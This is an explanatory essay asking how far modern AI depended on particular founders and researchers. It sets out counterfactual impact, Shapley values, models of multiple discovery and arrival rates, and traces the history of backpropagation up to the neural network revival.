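# Would AI Have Developed the Same Way Without Its Founders and Leading Researchers?

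## The question and the background it needs

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of a small number of research groups and companies, and the people who started them disagree about how much they themselves mattered. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all of today's AI. He said in 2023 that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, told a court in 2026 that OpenAI would not exist without him. Both men had a stake in the answer. Hinton was expressing regret about his life's work, and *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he called the thought "the normal excuse". Musk was suing OpenAI, and Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes a lawyer questioning him about how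 much money he had put in.

Nobody can check either claim directly, since both concern a history that did not happen. They also conflict less than they seem to, because Musk was talking about a company and Hinton about a body of research. It is quite possible that OpenAI needed Musk and that much the same kind of AI would have arrived without either man.

### Counterfactual impact and credit

The counterfactual impact of a person, an act or an organisation is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

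counterfactual impact = value of the world with the person − value of the world without the person

Judging a person's effect on AI means comparing the world with that person to the world without them. Anyone can observe the first, so all the difficulty lies in the second. It rests on a counterfactual conditional, which Futures of Science's *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) describes as an if-sentence whose first half goes against the facts.

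A person's counterfactual impact can differ greatly from what they visibly do. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a page from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander at an accident who pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR. The injured person regains consciousness but suffers permanent spinal damage, because the bystander has less training than the paramedics. The patient would have recovered fully under the paramedics' care, so although the bystander did save a life, their counterfactual impact was the spinal damage.

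People usually expect shares of credit to add up to the whole achievement, but counterfactual impacts often do not. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so removing either one changes little, and Sempere's subtraction gives each of them an impact of zero. This is called overdetermination, where each of several causes was enough on its own. The sum can also be too high. Suppose two donors each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project fails if either donor withdraws, so each has an impact of 15 units, and the total is 30. This is called joint necessity, and it is common in the founding of companies. Musk also told the court that OpenAI would not exist if Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had not once called him a "speciesist", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony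 vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk's two statements are compatible, because the company may have needed Musk, Page's remark and several other people. "It would not exist without me" can therefore be true of someone whose share of the credit is modest.

Being first doesn't show that a researcher made a difference either. Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of heredity, but other scientists ignored his work, and several rediscovered the laws decades later. A commenter on the forum post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* concludes that Mendel was first but didn't have much counterfactual impact. The essay *Leading The Parade* compares the general problem to a parade, where the person at the front may have no effect on the route. It names Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as someone who probably did change his field's direction.

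### Whether, when and in what form

The claim that "it would have happened anyway" conflates three questions: whether a result would have come at all, how much later, and in what form.

It is hard to argue that a technology would never have been developed without a particular person. The researcher Carl Shulman uses the example of Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yielding wheat helped to end famines in South Asia. Shulman argues that without Borlaug, others would eventually have made the same discoveries, because continued hunger would have pushed markets and governments to pay for the research. He therefore treats achievements of this kind as bringing a technology sooner. The same reasoning does not apply to a particular company, because nothing guarantees that a firm with the same name and people would have formed anyway. Much confusion about AI comes from treating "this lab would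 not exist" as if it meant "this technology would not exist".

Even if somebody else would have achieved the same result, the delay could have been anything from a week to twenty years. A person's or organisation's speed-up is the time by which they bring a result forward. Even a small speed-up can matter a great deal. Malaria killed about 781,000 people in 2009, and by Shulman's arithmetic, ending the disease a year earlier would save that many lives, a day earlier would save 2,139, and forty seconds earlier would save one. The benefit is easy to judge for malaria because everyone wants it gone sooner. People disagree about whether AI should be developed sooner, so a three-year speed-up might count for or against a founder.

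Form is the easiest of the three to overlook. It covers what AI's makers were aiming at, how much safety work they did, how much they published and who owned the result. Two histories could differ in these ways and still reach equally capable AI in the same year. A person can therefore have a large effect on form without speeding AI up at all, for instance by taking a post that someone equally able but less careful would otherwise have filled. The effect can also be harmful. 80,000 Hours warns that whoever starts a project may prevent somebody else from setting up a better version of it.

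Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in the same order and in the same way, whatever anyone now chooses. This position is called technological determinism. But evidence for one part of it is not necessarily evidence for the rest. For example, when two inventors file for the same patent on the same day, we learn a good deal about timing but little about who would have owned the industry or how they would have run it.

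### Imagining a person away

The answers also depend on how one removes the person and on what one leaves in place.

A person is replaceable if someone else would soon have done their work. In the standard example, a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job if this one had turned it down, so the surgeon's counterfactual impact is smaller than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours based much of its early advice on this argument but later retreated from it. When someone turns down a skilled job, the post often stays empty because there is no suitable substitute, according to 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Replaceability therefore depends on how many other people are able and willing to do the work. Hinton struggled to find a university that would let him study neural networks in the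 1970s, when few people wanted to, whereas a researcher who enters the field today has thousands of rivals.

The date of removal matters just as much, because two people can disagree about Hinton's importance simply by removing him at different dates. Computational Complexity (2016), a blog about theoretical computer science, proposes "What if you were never born?" as the only true measure of a person's influence. If Hinton had never been born, his students would have lacked his teaching, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI, so part of OpenAI's history would be removed too. If Hinton had instead retired in 2013, just after Google bought his company, his papers would already have been in print and his students trained, and the world without him would look much more like the real one. Removing him earlier gives a larger but less certain estimate of his influence, because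 it leaves decades in which other people might have filled the gap or taken the field in another direction.

Imagining AI's history without an organisation such as OpenAI also requires deciding what happens to its staff. If they are removed too, the field loses some of its leading researchers. If only the company is removed, Sutskever presumably continues his research at Google, where he worked before. The second assumption seems more sensible for most purposes, though it makes any organisation look more replaceable.

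If one lab had never existed, its rivals would have behaved differently too, so a counterfactual that removes the lab can't leave their records unchanged. Musk said in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). A race here means competition in which each lab moves faster or takes less care because its rivals might get ahead. If Musk is right, much of OpenAI's effect came through what it led other companies to do, which a count of its own inventions would not include.

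### Neural networks, compute and language models

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit, or neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight that sets how much that number counts, adds up the results and passes on an output. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel in an image and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

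A neural network learns what a 2 looks like from examples, not from a programmer's description. Its weights start as random numbers, so its first outputs are worthless, and training adjusts the weights. A computer runs the network on an example whose answer is known, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *ηg*, where *g*, the gradient, is the rate at which the error grows as *w* increases, and *η* is a small step size. The computer finds all the gradients efficiently by starting at the last layer and working backwards, a method called backpropagation. The number of training examples can range from thousands to trillions. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains the procedure in more detail.

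All this takes a lot of arithmetic. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and it depends on how many chips a lab has, how fast they are and how long they run. An ordinary computer's main processor does its calculations largely one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers designed to draw video games, has many small processors that work on different parts of a picture at once. Training a network can be split up in the same way. When two of Hinton's students trained an image-recognition network in 2012, they used two Nvidia GPUs with 512 of these small processors each, and the work went hundreds of times faster than it would have on an ordinary processor.

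For the counterfactual question, the important thing about these chips is who paid for them. Gamers did, for years, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang was not specifically thinking of AI when the company opened its GPUs to other kinds of calculation in 2006. Remove any one AI researcher from history and the chips still get faster. (Remove Huang and perhaps they are harder to use.)

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this well across a vast body of writing, it has to learn grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Further training turns it into an assistant that can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known example. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gives a rough idea of how much the supply of computing power limits when a model can be built. Barnett and his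 co-authors infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model of its level existed only from around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. They take the short gap as a sign that inventions follow quickly once they become possible, but the gap would also be short if a few people had pushed unusually hard. If the estimate is right, nobody could have built GPT-4 by the same methods more than about two years earlier, but the estimate doesn't show how much later other people would have built it.

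Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Some definitions are stricter than others, so whether a given system qualifies can depend on the definition. AGI matters to this history mainly as a goal, because some of the organisations below set out to build it when most researchers did not take the idea seriously.

### The main labs

A lab, in discussions of AI, is a company or institute that trains the most capable models. Four matter most here.

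- 2010: DeepMind, in London. Founders: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014.
- 2011: Google Brain, a research team inside Google. Founders: Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado. Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.
- 2015: OpenAI, in San Francisco. Founders include Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk.
- 2021: Anthropic, in San Francisco. Founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees.

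At the end of 2026, the three labs that remain after Google's merger are still in front. On 17 November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its combined measure of ability, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The margins are small, with Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 65 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). The order also changes with the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, are further back. The best was 12 points behind the leader when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October.

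A single lab could have mattered a great deal even though another was always just behind, because the labs are not independent of one another. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google, so the rival that might have replaced a lab sometimes exists only because that lab did.

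## How to estimate the years a person saved

To say that someone brought a result forward by three years, researchers need to know when it would have arrived without them. No record contains that date, so they infer it from how soon a rival reached the same result, how often people make the same discovery independently, how many rivals were trying, how far the result stood above a trend, what happened to other fields when a leading scientist died, and how much money the person attracted. These methods can give very different answers for the same person.

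### The runner-up gap

The most direct method is to find out when the next independent group reached the same result. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle invented the jet engine independently in the 1930s, according to Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). An aircraft with von Ohain's engine first flew in August 1939 and one with Whittle's in May 1941, so without von Ohain the world would have waited a little under two years longer for such a flight. This interval is the runner-up gap. Calculating it takes only two dates, plus some reason to think that the groups worked independently, and the answer comes out in years. Gaps are often short. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, cites a study of American patent disputes in which both sides had a working model within six months of each other in 45 percent of cases, and within a year in 70 percent. (These inventors were close enough to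 fight over who was first, so inventors in general are presumably further apart.)

The gap between two discoveries underestimates the years saved if the second group copied the first. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how Goodyear had made it. Without Goodyear, he would have had no sample. Even a rumour of success can shorten the gap. Lipton and Regan (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two’s?*, puzzle over mathematical problems that stay open for decades until two people solve them at once. They would find this less mysterious if one solver had heard only that somebody had succeeded. AI labs usually announce their results, so their rivals nearly always learn at least that much.

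News can also have the opposite effect, by leading a rival to give up. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard wrote in 1949 that he had dropped a set of questions when he saw several others following the same line. A rival who gives up leaves no finishing date to compare, so the gap looks long or infinite even if that rival would have finished within months. According to Brooke, a historian of science, the sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries made only once generally had rivals who gave up in this way. That is hard to test, but patent data provide a hint. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent. After it began to publish them at 18 months, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 percent, Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* So some inventors do stop when they learn that somebody is ahead,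 though many carry on or never look.

### Counting multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. These are called multiples, and discoveries that only one person or team makes are called singletons. Ogburn and Thomas took their list as evidence that inventions become more or less inevitable once their ingredients exist. For example, they suggested that the railroad and the electric motor made the electric railroad inevitable. By 1961 Merton had found 261 multiples, and he noticed that people had been rediscovering the idea of multiples itself for centuries.

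A list of multiples can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that happened only once. Clancy collected studies that count everything in some field, duplicated or not. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein models in a shared databank before they publish, and 2.9 percent of those proteins had independent teams working on them. Only about 0.02 percent of US patent applications led to a formal dispute over who was first. Potter got a far higher figure for famous inventions. He took about 190 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, dating from 1800 to 1970. He found more than one plausible description or attempt for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success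 for 72, or 38 percent.

Importance probably accounts for much of the difference. Scientists can often tell in advance which proteins matter, and the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of backup discoverers, but the details have few. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because hardly anyone is looking for them. Potter doubts that this is much of a risk, since his list includes such inventions and still contains many multiples. However, he hasn't separated the two groups and regards his evidence as weak. The exception is the interesting case for AI, because an approach that most researchers have written off doesn't attract rivals the way a famous open problem does.

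Even a high rate of multiples doesn't make discoveries inevitable. Suppose that chance decides how many people hit on each possible discovery in some period, and that the average is *m* people per discovery. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare and independent events, then gives the probability that exactly *k* people make it:

P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a model of discovery in which a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples. The apples stand for possible discoveries. With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, 37 percent of them (e^(−1)) have no discoverer, another 37 percent have one, 18 percent have two and 8 percent have three or more.

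The psychologist Dean Simonton tested this in 1978 against the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, and found that the Poisson formula predicts almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. The summary in Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199* concludes that scientific progress is largely indeterminate, and that luck plays too big a part for either social determinism or the "great genius" theory to hold. A year later he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance was again the best explanation, followed by the general state of knowledge at the time.

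This undermines the inference that discoveries are inevitable because many of them are multiples. On the Poisson model, Potter's 38 percent corresponds to an average of about 0.9 discoverers per invention, which would leave about 41 percent of possible inventions unmade. With an average of one, 58 percent of the discoveries made have a single discoverer, and without that person nobody would make the discovery in that period.

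The 37 percent figure is uncertain because nobody can count missed discoveries. It is an extrapolation from the rest of the distribution, and other chance mechanisms fit the same lists but give a different share of failures. The figure also covers only one period. At the same average, people would make 63 percent of the remaining discoveries in the next period of equal length. A discovery can therefore be nearly inevitable over a century but far from inevitable over a decade, and most disputes about AI concern years or decades.

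More recent evidence casts doubt on the Poisson model itself. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work in later citations. They found that breakthroughs typically come as multiples, and they side with Merton in crediting historical context over individual genius. But some discoveries attracted far more people than a Poisson distribution would predict. This is a problem for determinists too, because for any given average number of discoverers, the more people crowd onto a few discoveries, the more of the others go unmade. Two papers that displace the same reference may differ substantially in content, so the method probably counts some multiples that a historian would not.

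### Arrival rates

Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that multiple independent discoveries alone can't settle the question, because we know who made a discovery but usually not how many others were trying. We therefore don't know how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. If funders cut the number working on it to one or two, the discovery may stop being inevitable for some time.

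An arrival-rate model turns this into a number of years. Let *n* be the number of independent rivals who remain once the person is gone, and let *r* be the rate at which each of them succeeds per year. The rates add up, so the rivals together succeed at a rate of *nr* a year:

expected delay = 1/(*nr*)

chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years = e^(−*nrt*)

Suppose a researcher makes a breakthrough while four other groups are trying, each of which would succeed at an average rate of 0.1 times a year. Without the researcher, the combined rate is 0.4 a year, so the expected delay is 2.5 years. Half the time, one of the rivals succeeds within 1.7 years, but 14 percent of the time, none has succeeded after five. With forty rivals instead of four, the expected delay is three months.

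This model fits Merton's view that other people would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. According to Kelly, Lord Kelvin took part in 30 multiples. Someone else could replace Kelvin on each of these, but it might take dozens of people to replace him on all of them. AI researchers with one famous result therefore need to be treated separately from those with ten, even if someone else was close to each result.

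Both *n* and *r* are hard to estimate. Clancy gets a rough combined rate from how often a rival publishes a scientist's idea first. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will within twenty years. For important ideas he considers a chance of 10 percent a year, which lowers the chance of a twenty-year wait to 12 percent. Lipton and Regan looked at five famous theorems that had stayed open for about 25 years on average, and inferred that a second independent proof should appear within a year in about 4 percent of cases. This puzzled them, because such coincidences seemed more common in the fields they knew best.

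The mathematician Timothy Gowers objected in a comment on their post that a problem's difficulty changes over time, because other people's results supply new tools that turn a hopeless problem into one that several people can solve. Another commenter gave the example of the HOMFLY polynomial, a formula that helps to tell knots apart, which four groups submitted to the same journal within a few days in 1984. The commenter thinks that somebody could easily have found it in the 1960s, but all four groups were inspired by recent work by Vaughan Jones. Jones may have been harder to replace than any of the four groups, so when several people reach a result at once, it can be a sign that somebody mattered a great deal at the step before.

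The delay is shorter if the rate of discovery rises over time. With two rivals, each with a rate of 0.1 per year, the expected wait is five years. If the number of rivals grows to twenty after three years, the expected wait drops to about two and a half. The number of AI researchers has also grown, so a constant rate based on the number of early researchers would exaggerate the years each of them saved.

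Uncertainty about the rate, by contrast, raises the expected delay. If the combined rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.04 a year, the expected delay is nearly 14 years, the average of 2.5 and 25. Averaging the two rates first would give only 4.5 years. Estimating the rate from a single runner-up gap is also risky. If rivals succeed at a constant rate, a one-year gap is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true average wait between three months and forty years.

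### Departures from a trend

Some results have a size as well as a date. If AI models grow at a steady pace and one of them lands far above the line, its makers were early by however long the trend would have taken to catch up. Call the yearly growth *g* and the jump above the trend *J*. After *t* years the trend has multiplied by *g*^*t*, and setting this equal to *J* gives:

years gained = ln(*J*) / ln(*g*)

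When the trend is fourfold growth a year, a tenfold jump equals ln(10)/ln(4), or about 1.7 years of progress at that rate. This method doesn't require comparison with rivals, so it is useful when only one lab was trying. It is a natural way to judge GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

The estimate depends heavily on the trend. A tenfold jump equals 3.3 years of progress if the trend is a doubling every year, but only one year if the trend is tenfold growth every year. A handful of earlier models is rarely enough to estimate the growth rate well. The trend also includes the effects of the person's earlier work, so the formula measures only their latest contribution. Anyone who searches a noisy series for its biggest jump will find one, even if nobody did anything unusual.

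The estimate also depends on what the trend line measures. A lab that trains a model with ten times the expected compute has certainly brought spending forward, but it has brought ability forward only if the ability comes from the spending. Whether the gain lasts can't be known on the day of the jump, because it depends on later models. The lead was temporary if they stall until the old line catches up, but the field stays 1.7 years ahead if they keep rising in parallel with it.

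### Deaths and wars

The timing of a scientist's death often has little to do with the state of their research, so economists can use such deaths as a natural experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) started from 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. It followed 3,076 narrow subfields in which those 452 had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose elite scientists had survived.

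Papers by the stars' former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the total rose by 5.2 percent, though that estimate is imprecise and the data are also consistent with no change. After five years the outsiders' extra papers fully offset the collaborators' decline. Azoulay had earlier looked only at collaborators and found that their productivity dropped by 5 to 8 percent, according to Inside Higher Ed. That result alone would suggest that a star's death simply sets a field back.

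The newcomers mostly came from other fields rather than from among the star's direct competitors. They built on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. They had stayed away while the star was alive, apparently because they didn't want to challenge a leading figure rather than because the star controlled grants or journals. Other scientists could therefore replace the amount of research the stars produced, but the stars' presence affected its direction, and not always for the better.

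This result is hard to convert into an estimate of how much one person sped up AI. The study counts papers and grants, and more papers may not bring a particular breakthrough closer. A scientist who dies at 61 leaves behind published work and trained students, so the results apply to losing someone late, as if Hinton had retired in 2013, and are little help with a world in which he was never born. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where research is so expensive that a few huge teams do most of it. Training the largest AI models is closer to that than to the work of a typical biology lab.

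Wars cut contact between scientists but leave most of them in place. After the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. Clancy describes how the topics of the two sides' papers then drifted further apart each year, though one might have expected both sides to keep finding the same things. The Cold War had similar effects in mathematics. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians opened up, he learned they had done a lot of work on such problems.

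Nuclear research in the Second World War is a better case for the determinists. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, isolated by secrecy, each worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction. Kelly takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable at that time. But what people did with the formula was not inevitable, since the teams wrote it differently and valued it differently. Four teams treated it as just theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build a bomb.

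### Turning money into time

A founder or funder may matter mainly because of the money they bring in. If progress depends on the total that a field has spent so far, then extra money saves the time that the field would have needed to spend the same amount:

time saved = (extra investment / yearly investment) × relative effectiveness

Suppose the field spends $100 billion a year and someone attracts a further $10 billion. That saves a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. If the new money is spent more directly on the result, so that each dollar contributes three times as much as the average dollar, it saves more than fifteen weeks. This multiplier is usually a guess, and the time saved is proportional to it. People have argued over these quantities in response to the safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

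Money counts as "extra" only if AI would not have received it otherwise. If half of the $10 billion would have reached AI through another company, the time saved is half as large. But one investment may persuade other people to invest, which would increase the time saved. Returns also diminish, because a lab with twice the staff and chips doesn't work twice as fast. If speed rises only with the square root of spending, the five weeks shrink to about two and a half.

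If only the running total of spending counts, the time an early gift saved is its size divided by the field's annual spending when the result finally arrives. A gift of $10 million to a field that spends $50 million a year would save ten weeks at that rate, but less than an hour if the field spends $100 billion a year by the time of the result. Early funders can have saved months or years only if their money paid for something that later money could not quickly buy, such as an idea that others had to build on or people who took years to train.

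### Why individual effects cannot be added

Adding up each person's speed-up gives too large a total when several people were all needed for the same advance, and too small a total when any one of them would have been enough. Suppose two founders, A and B, start a company that brings AI forward by two years. If the company needed both of them, removing either one loses the full two years, so each gets credit for two and the total is four. If either would have built the same company alone, removing just one changes nothing, so each gets credit for zero and the total is zero.

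The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the two years so that the shares always add up. Imagine that the founders join one at a time. Credit each with whatever they add on joining, and average over every order in which they could have joined. With two founders there are two orders. If *v* stands for the years that a given set of founders would gain, then:

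A's Shapley value = ½ × *v*(A) + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

| Case | *v*(A) | *v*(B) | *v*(A and B) | Counterfactual impact of A and of B | Shapley value of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company needs both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A alone could do half | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

Sempere prefers the Shapley value to plain counterfactual impact. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit or blame, but it doesn't show what would have happened without A. If the company needs both founders, A's departure loses two years, and if either founder is enough, it loses none, yet A's Shapley value is one year in both cases. The value also depends on whom one counts. Including a third person whom the company needed just as much reduces each share to two thirds of a year, although A and B have done nothing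 differently. The calculation also takes a lot of guesswork, because every possible set of people needs its own estimate. For ten people there are 1,024 sets, and only one of them matches what actually happened.

Another reason many large effects can add up to a small total is that some people delay AI. If a hundred independent influences each shift the date by one month, randomly earlier or later, they largely cancel out, and the typical net shift is only ten months.

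### Bottlenecks

Suppose that a result needs both an idea, which somebody has in 2017, and cheap compute, which becomes available in 2020. The result can't arrive before the later of the two, so it arrives in 2020. Now remove the person with the idea, and let someone else have it four years later, in 2021. The result moves from 2020 to 2021. A four-year delay to the idea has delayed the result by one year, because the first three years would have passed in waiting for compute anyway. In general:

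delay to the result = delay to the idea − years the idea would have had to wait (or zero, if that is negative)

In this example, the runner-up gap for the idea is four years, but the result slips by only one, so using the gap as the speed-up for the result would overstate it by a factor of four. Bottlenecks also mean that the effects of separate changes can't simply be added. If cheap compute comes a year late, the result again slips to 2021. If the idea is also four years late, the result still slips only to 2021, so two delays that would each set the result back a year set it back only one year together. And if the idea and the compute both arrive in 2020, bringing just one of them forward gains nothing, while bringing both forward by a year gains a year.

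The idea for the transistor came long before a working one. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, but Potter thinks the materials of the day would almost certainly have made a working version impossible. Bell Labs sought a patent for its own transistor 22 years later, in 1948, and Lilienfeld's idea had probably not made it arrive any sooner.

The hourglass is the opposite case. Asterisk magazine describes a database of over 1,550 technologies and the earlier inventions each one depended on. Hourglasses need blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East were making about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. As far as anyone knows, nobody combined the materials for more than a thousand years, so one inventive person could have brought the hourglass forward by centuries. Whether an early idea in AI was more like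 Lilienfeld's transistor or the hourglass depends on how much of the necessary data and compute already existed when someone thought of it.

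## The revival of neural networks, 1986 to 2012

Neural networks became popular in the late 1980s, after researchers learned how to train networks with several layers. Interest then faded, and most of the field worked on other methods until October 2012, when a network from Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hinton was involved in both revivals, and other people were working on the same thing each time.

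### How backpropagation works

A network with a single layer of weights is easy to train because each example includes the correct outputs. A network with hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output, is harder to train because the examples don't include correct values for those neurons. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to calculate how much each hidden neuron contributed to the error.

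The network first runs forwards. Each neuron *j* takes the weighted sum of the outputs *y* before it and squeezes it into an output between 0 and 1:

*x*ⱼ = sum over *i* of *w*ⱼᵢ*y*ᵢ

*y*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*ⱼ))

The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and the right answers *d*. The computer then works backwards, giving every neuron an error signal *δ*, the rate at which the error grows as that neuron's total input *x* increases. For an output neuron this is:

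*δ*ⱼ = (*y*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ) × *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ)

For a hidden neuron *i*, the computer adds up the error signals of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight:

*δ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ(1 − *y*ᵢ) × sum over *j* of *w*ⱼᵢ*δ*ⱼ

The gradient of a weight is then *δ*ⱼ*y*ᵢ, the error signal at the end of the connection times the output at its start.

Suppose an output neuron gives 0.7 when the right answer is 1. Its error signal is −0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or −0.063. If a hidden neuron with an output of 0.5 connects to it through a weight of 2, the gradient of that weight is −0.063 × 0.5, or about −0.03. The minus sign means a larger weight would give a smaller error, so training raises the weight. The hidden neuron's own error signal is 0.25 × 2 × −0.063, also about −0.03, and the computer uses it to adjust the weights one layer further back.

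Backpropagation finds the gradients for all of a network's weights in one pass forwards and one pass back. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and see whether the error falls. A network with 60 million weights, the size of the 2012 winner, would need 60 million runs to adjust every weight once. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once built a learning machine that worked roughly this way, but it failed, as Liu recounts in *backstory of backpropagation*.

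Backpropagation also lets hidden neurons learn useful features that nobody specified. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network on 100 of the 104 relationships in two family trees, one English and one Italian, and it got the other four right. One hidden neuron had learned to distinguish the two nationalities and another to distinguish the generations, although the inputs didn't indicate either.

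### The inventors of backpropagation

Seppo Linnainmaa described the method now called backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long calculations and didn't mention neural networks. Hardly anyone cited the thesis before the 2010s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, arrived at the same method around 1971 by trying to turn Freud's idea of psychic energy into mathematics. His committee first doubted that it would work and later told him it was too trivial for a Harvard thesis. He graduated in 1974 by applying it to a forecasting model of nationalism, and by Liu's account he didn't publish it properly until about 1982.

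That same year the psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in San Diego by extending an older rule for single-layer networks. Yann LeCun published a variant in France in 1985, and David Parker described another in the United States. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged both as independent discoveries. They did not cite Werbos or Linnainmaa, and Rumelhart later said he had never heard of Werbos's work.

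Backpropagation is one of the clearest cases of multiple independent discovery in the history of science. Its inventors started from work on rounding errors, Freud's ideas and an old learning rule, so they are very unlikely to have copied one another. Control engineers already had closely related methods. *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019) describes the wider technique, automatic differentiation, as perhaps "one of the most rediscovered ideas in the scientific literature".

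Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams saved no time on backpropagation as measured by the runner-up gap, since two rivals had written up the algorithm the year before. Their contribution was to get people to use it. Backpropagation had existed for 15 years with almost no effect on neural networks, and researchers in the field reinvented it several times before the 1986 work made it famous, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015).

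Hinton himself was slow to adopt the method. When Rumelhart told him about it in 1982, Hinton argued that it wouldn't work, and then that it would get stuck in solutions that were only locally best. He spent more than a year on a rival, the Boltzmann machine, before returning to the method in desperation. All ten students in his research group refused to program it, so he did it himself over a weekend. Meanwhile, Terrence Sejnowski had learned of the method from Rumelhart in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine. He then trained NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud and appeared on prime-time television. With Sejnowski, Rumelhart and LeCun all at work, the first revival would probably have come no more than two or three years later without Hinton.

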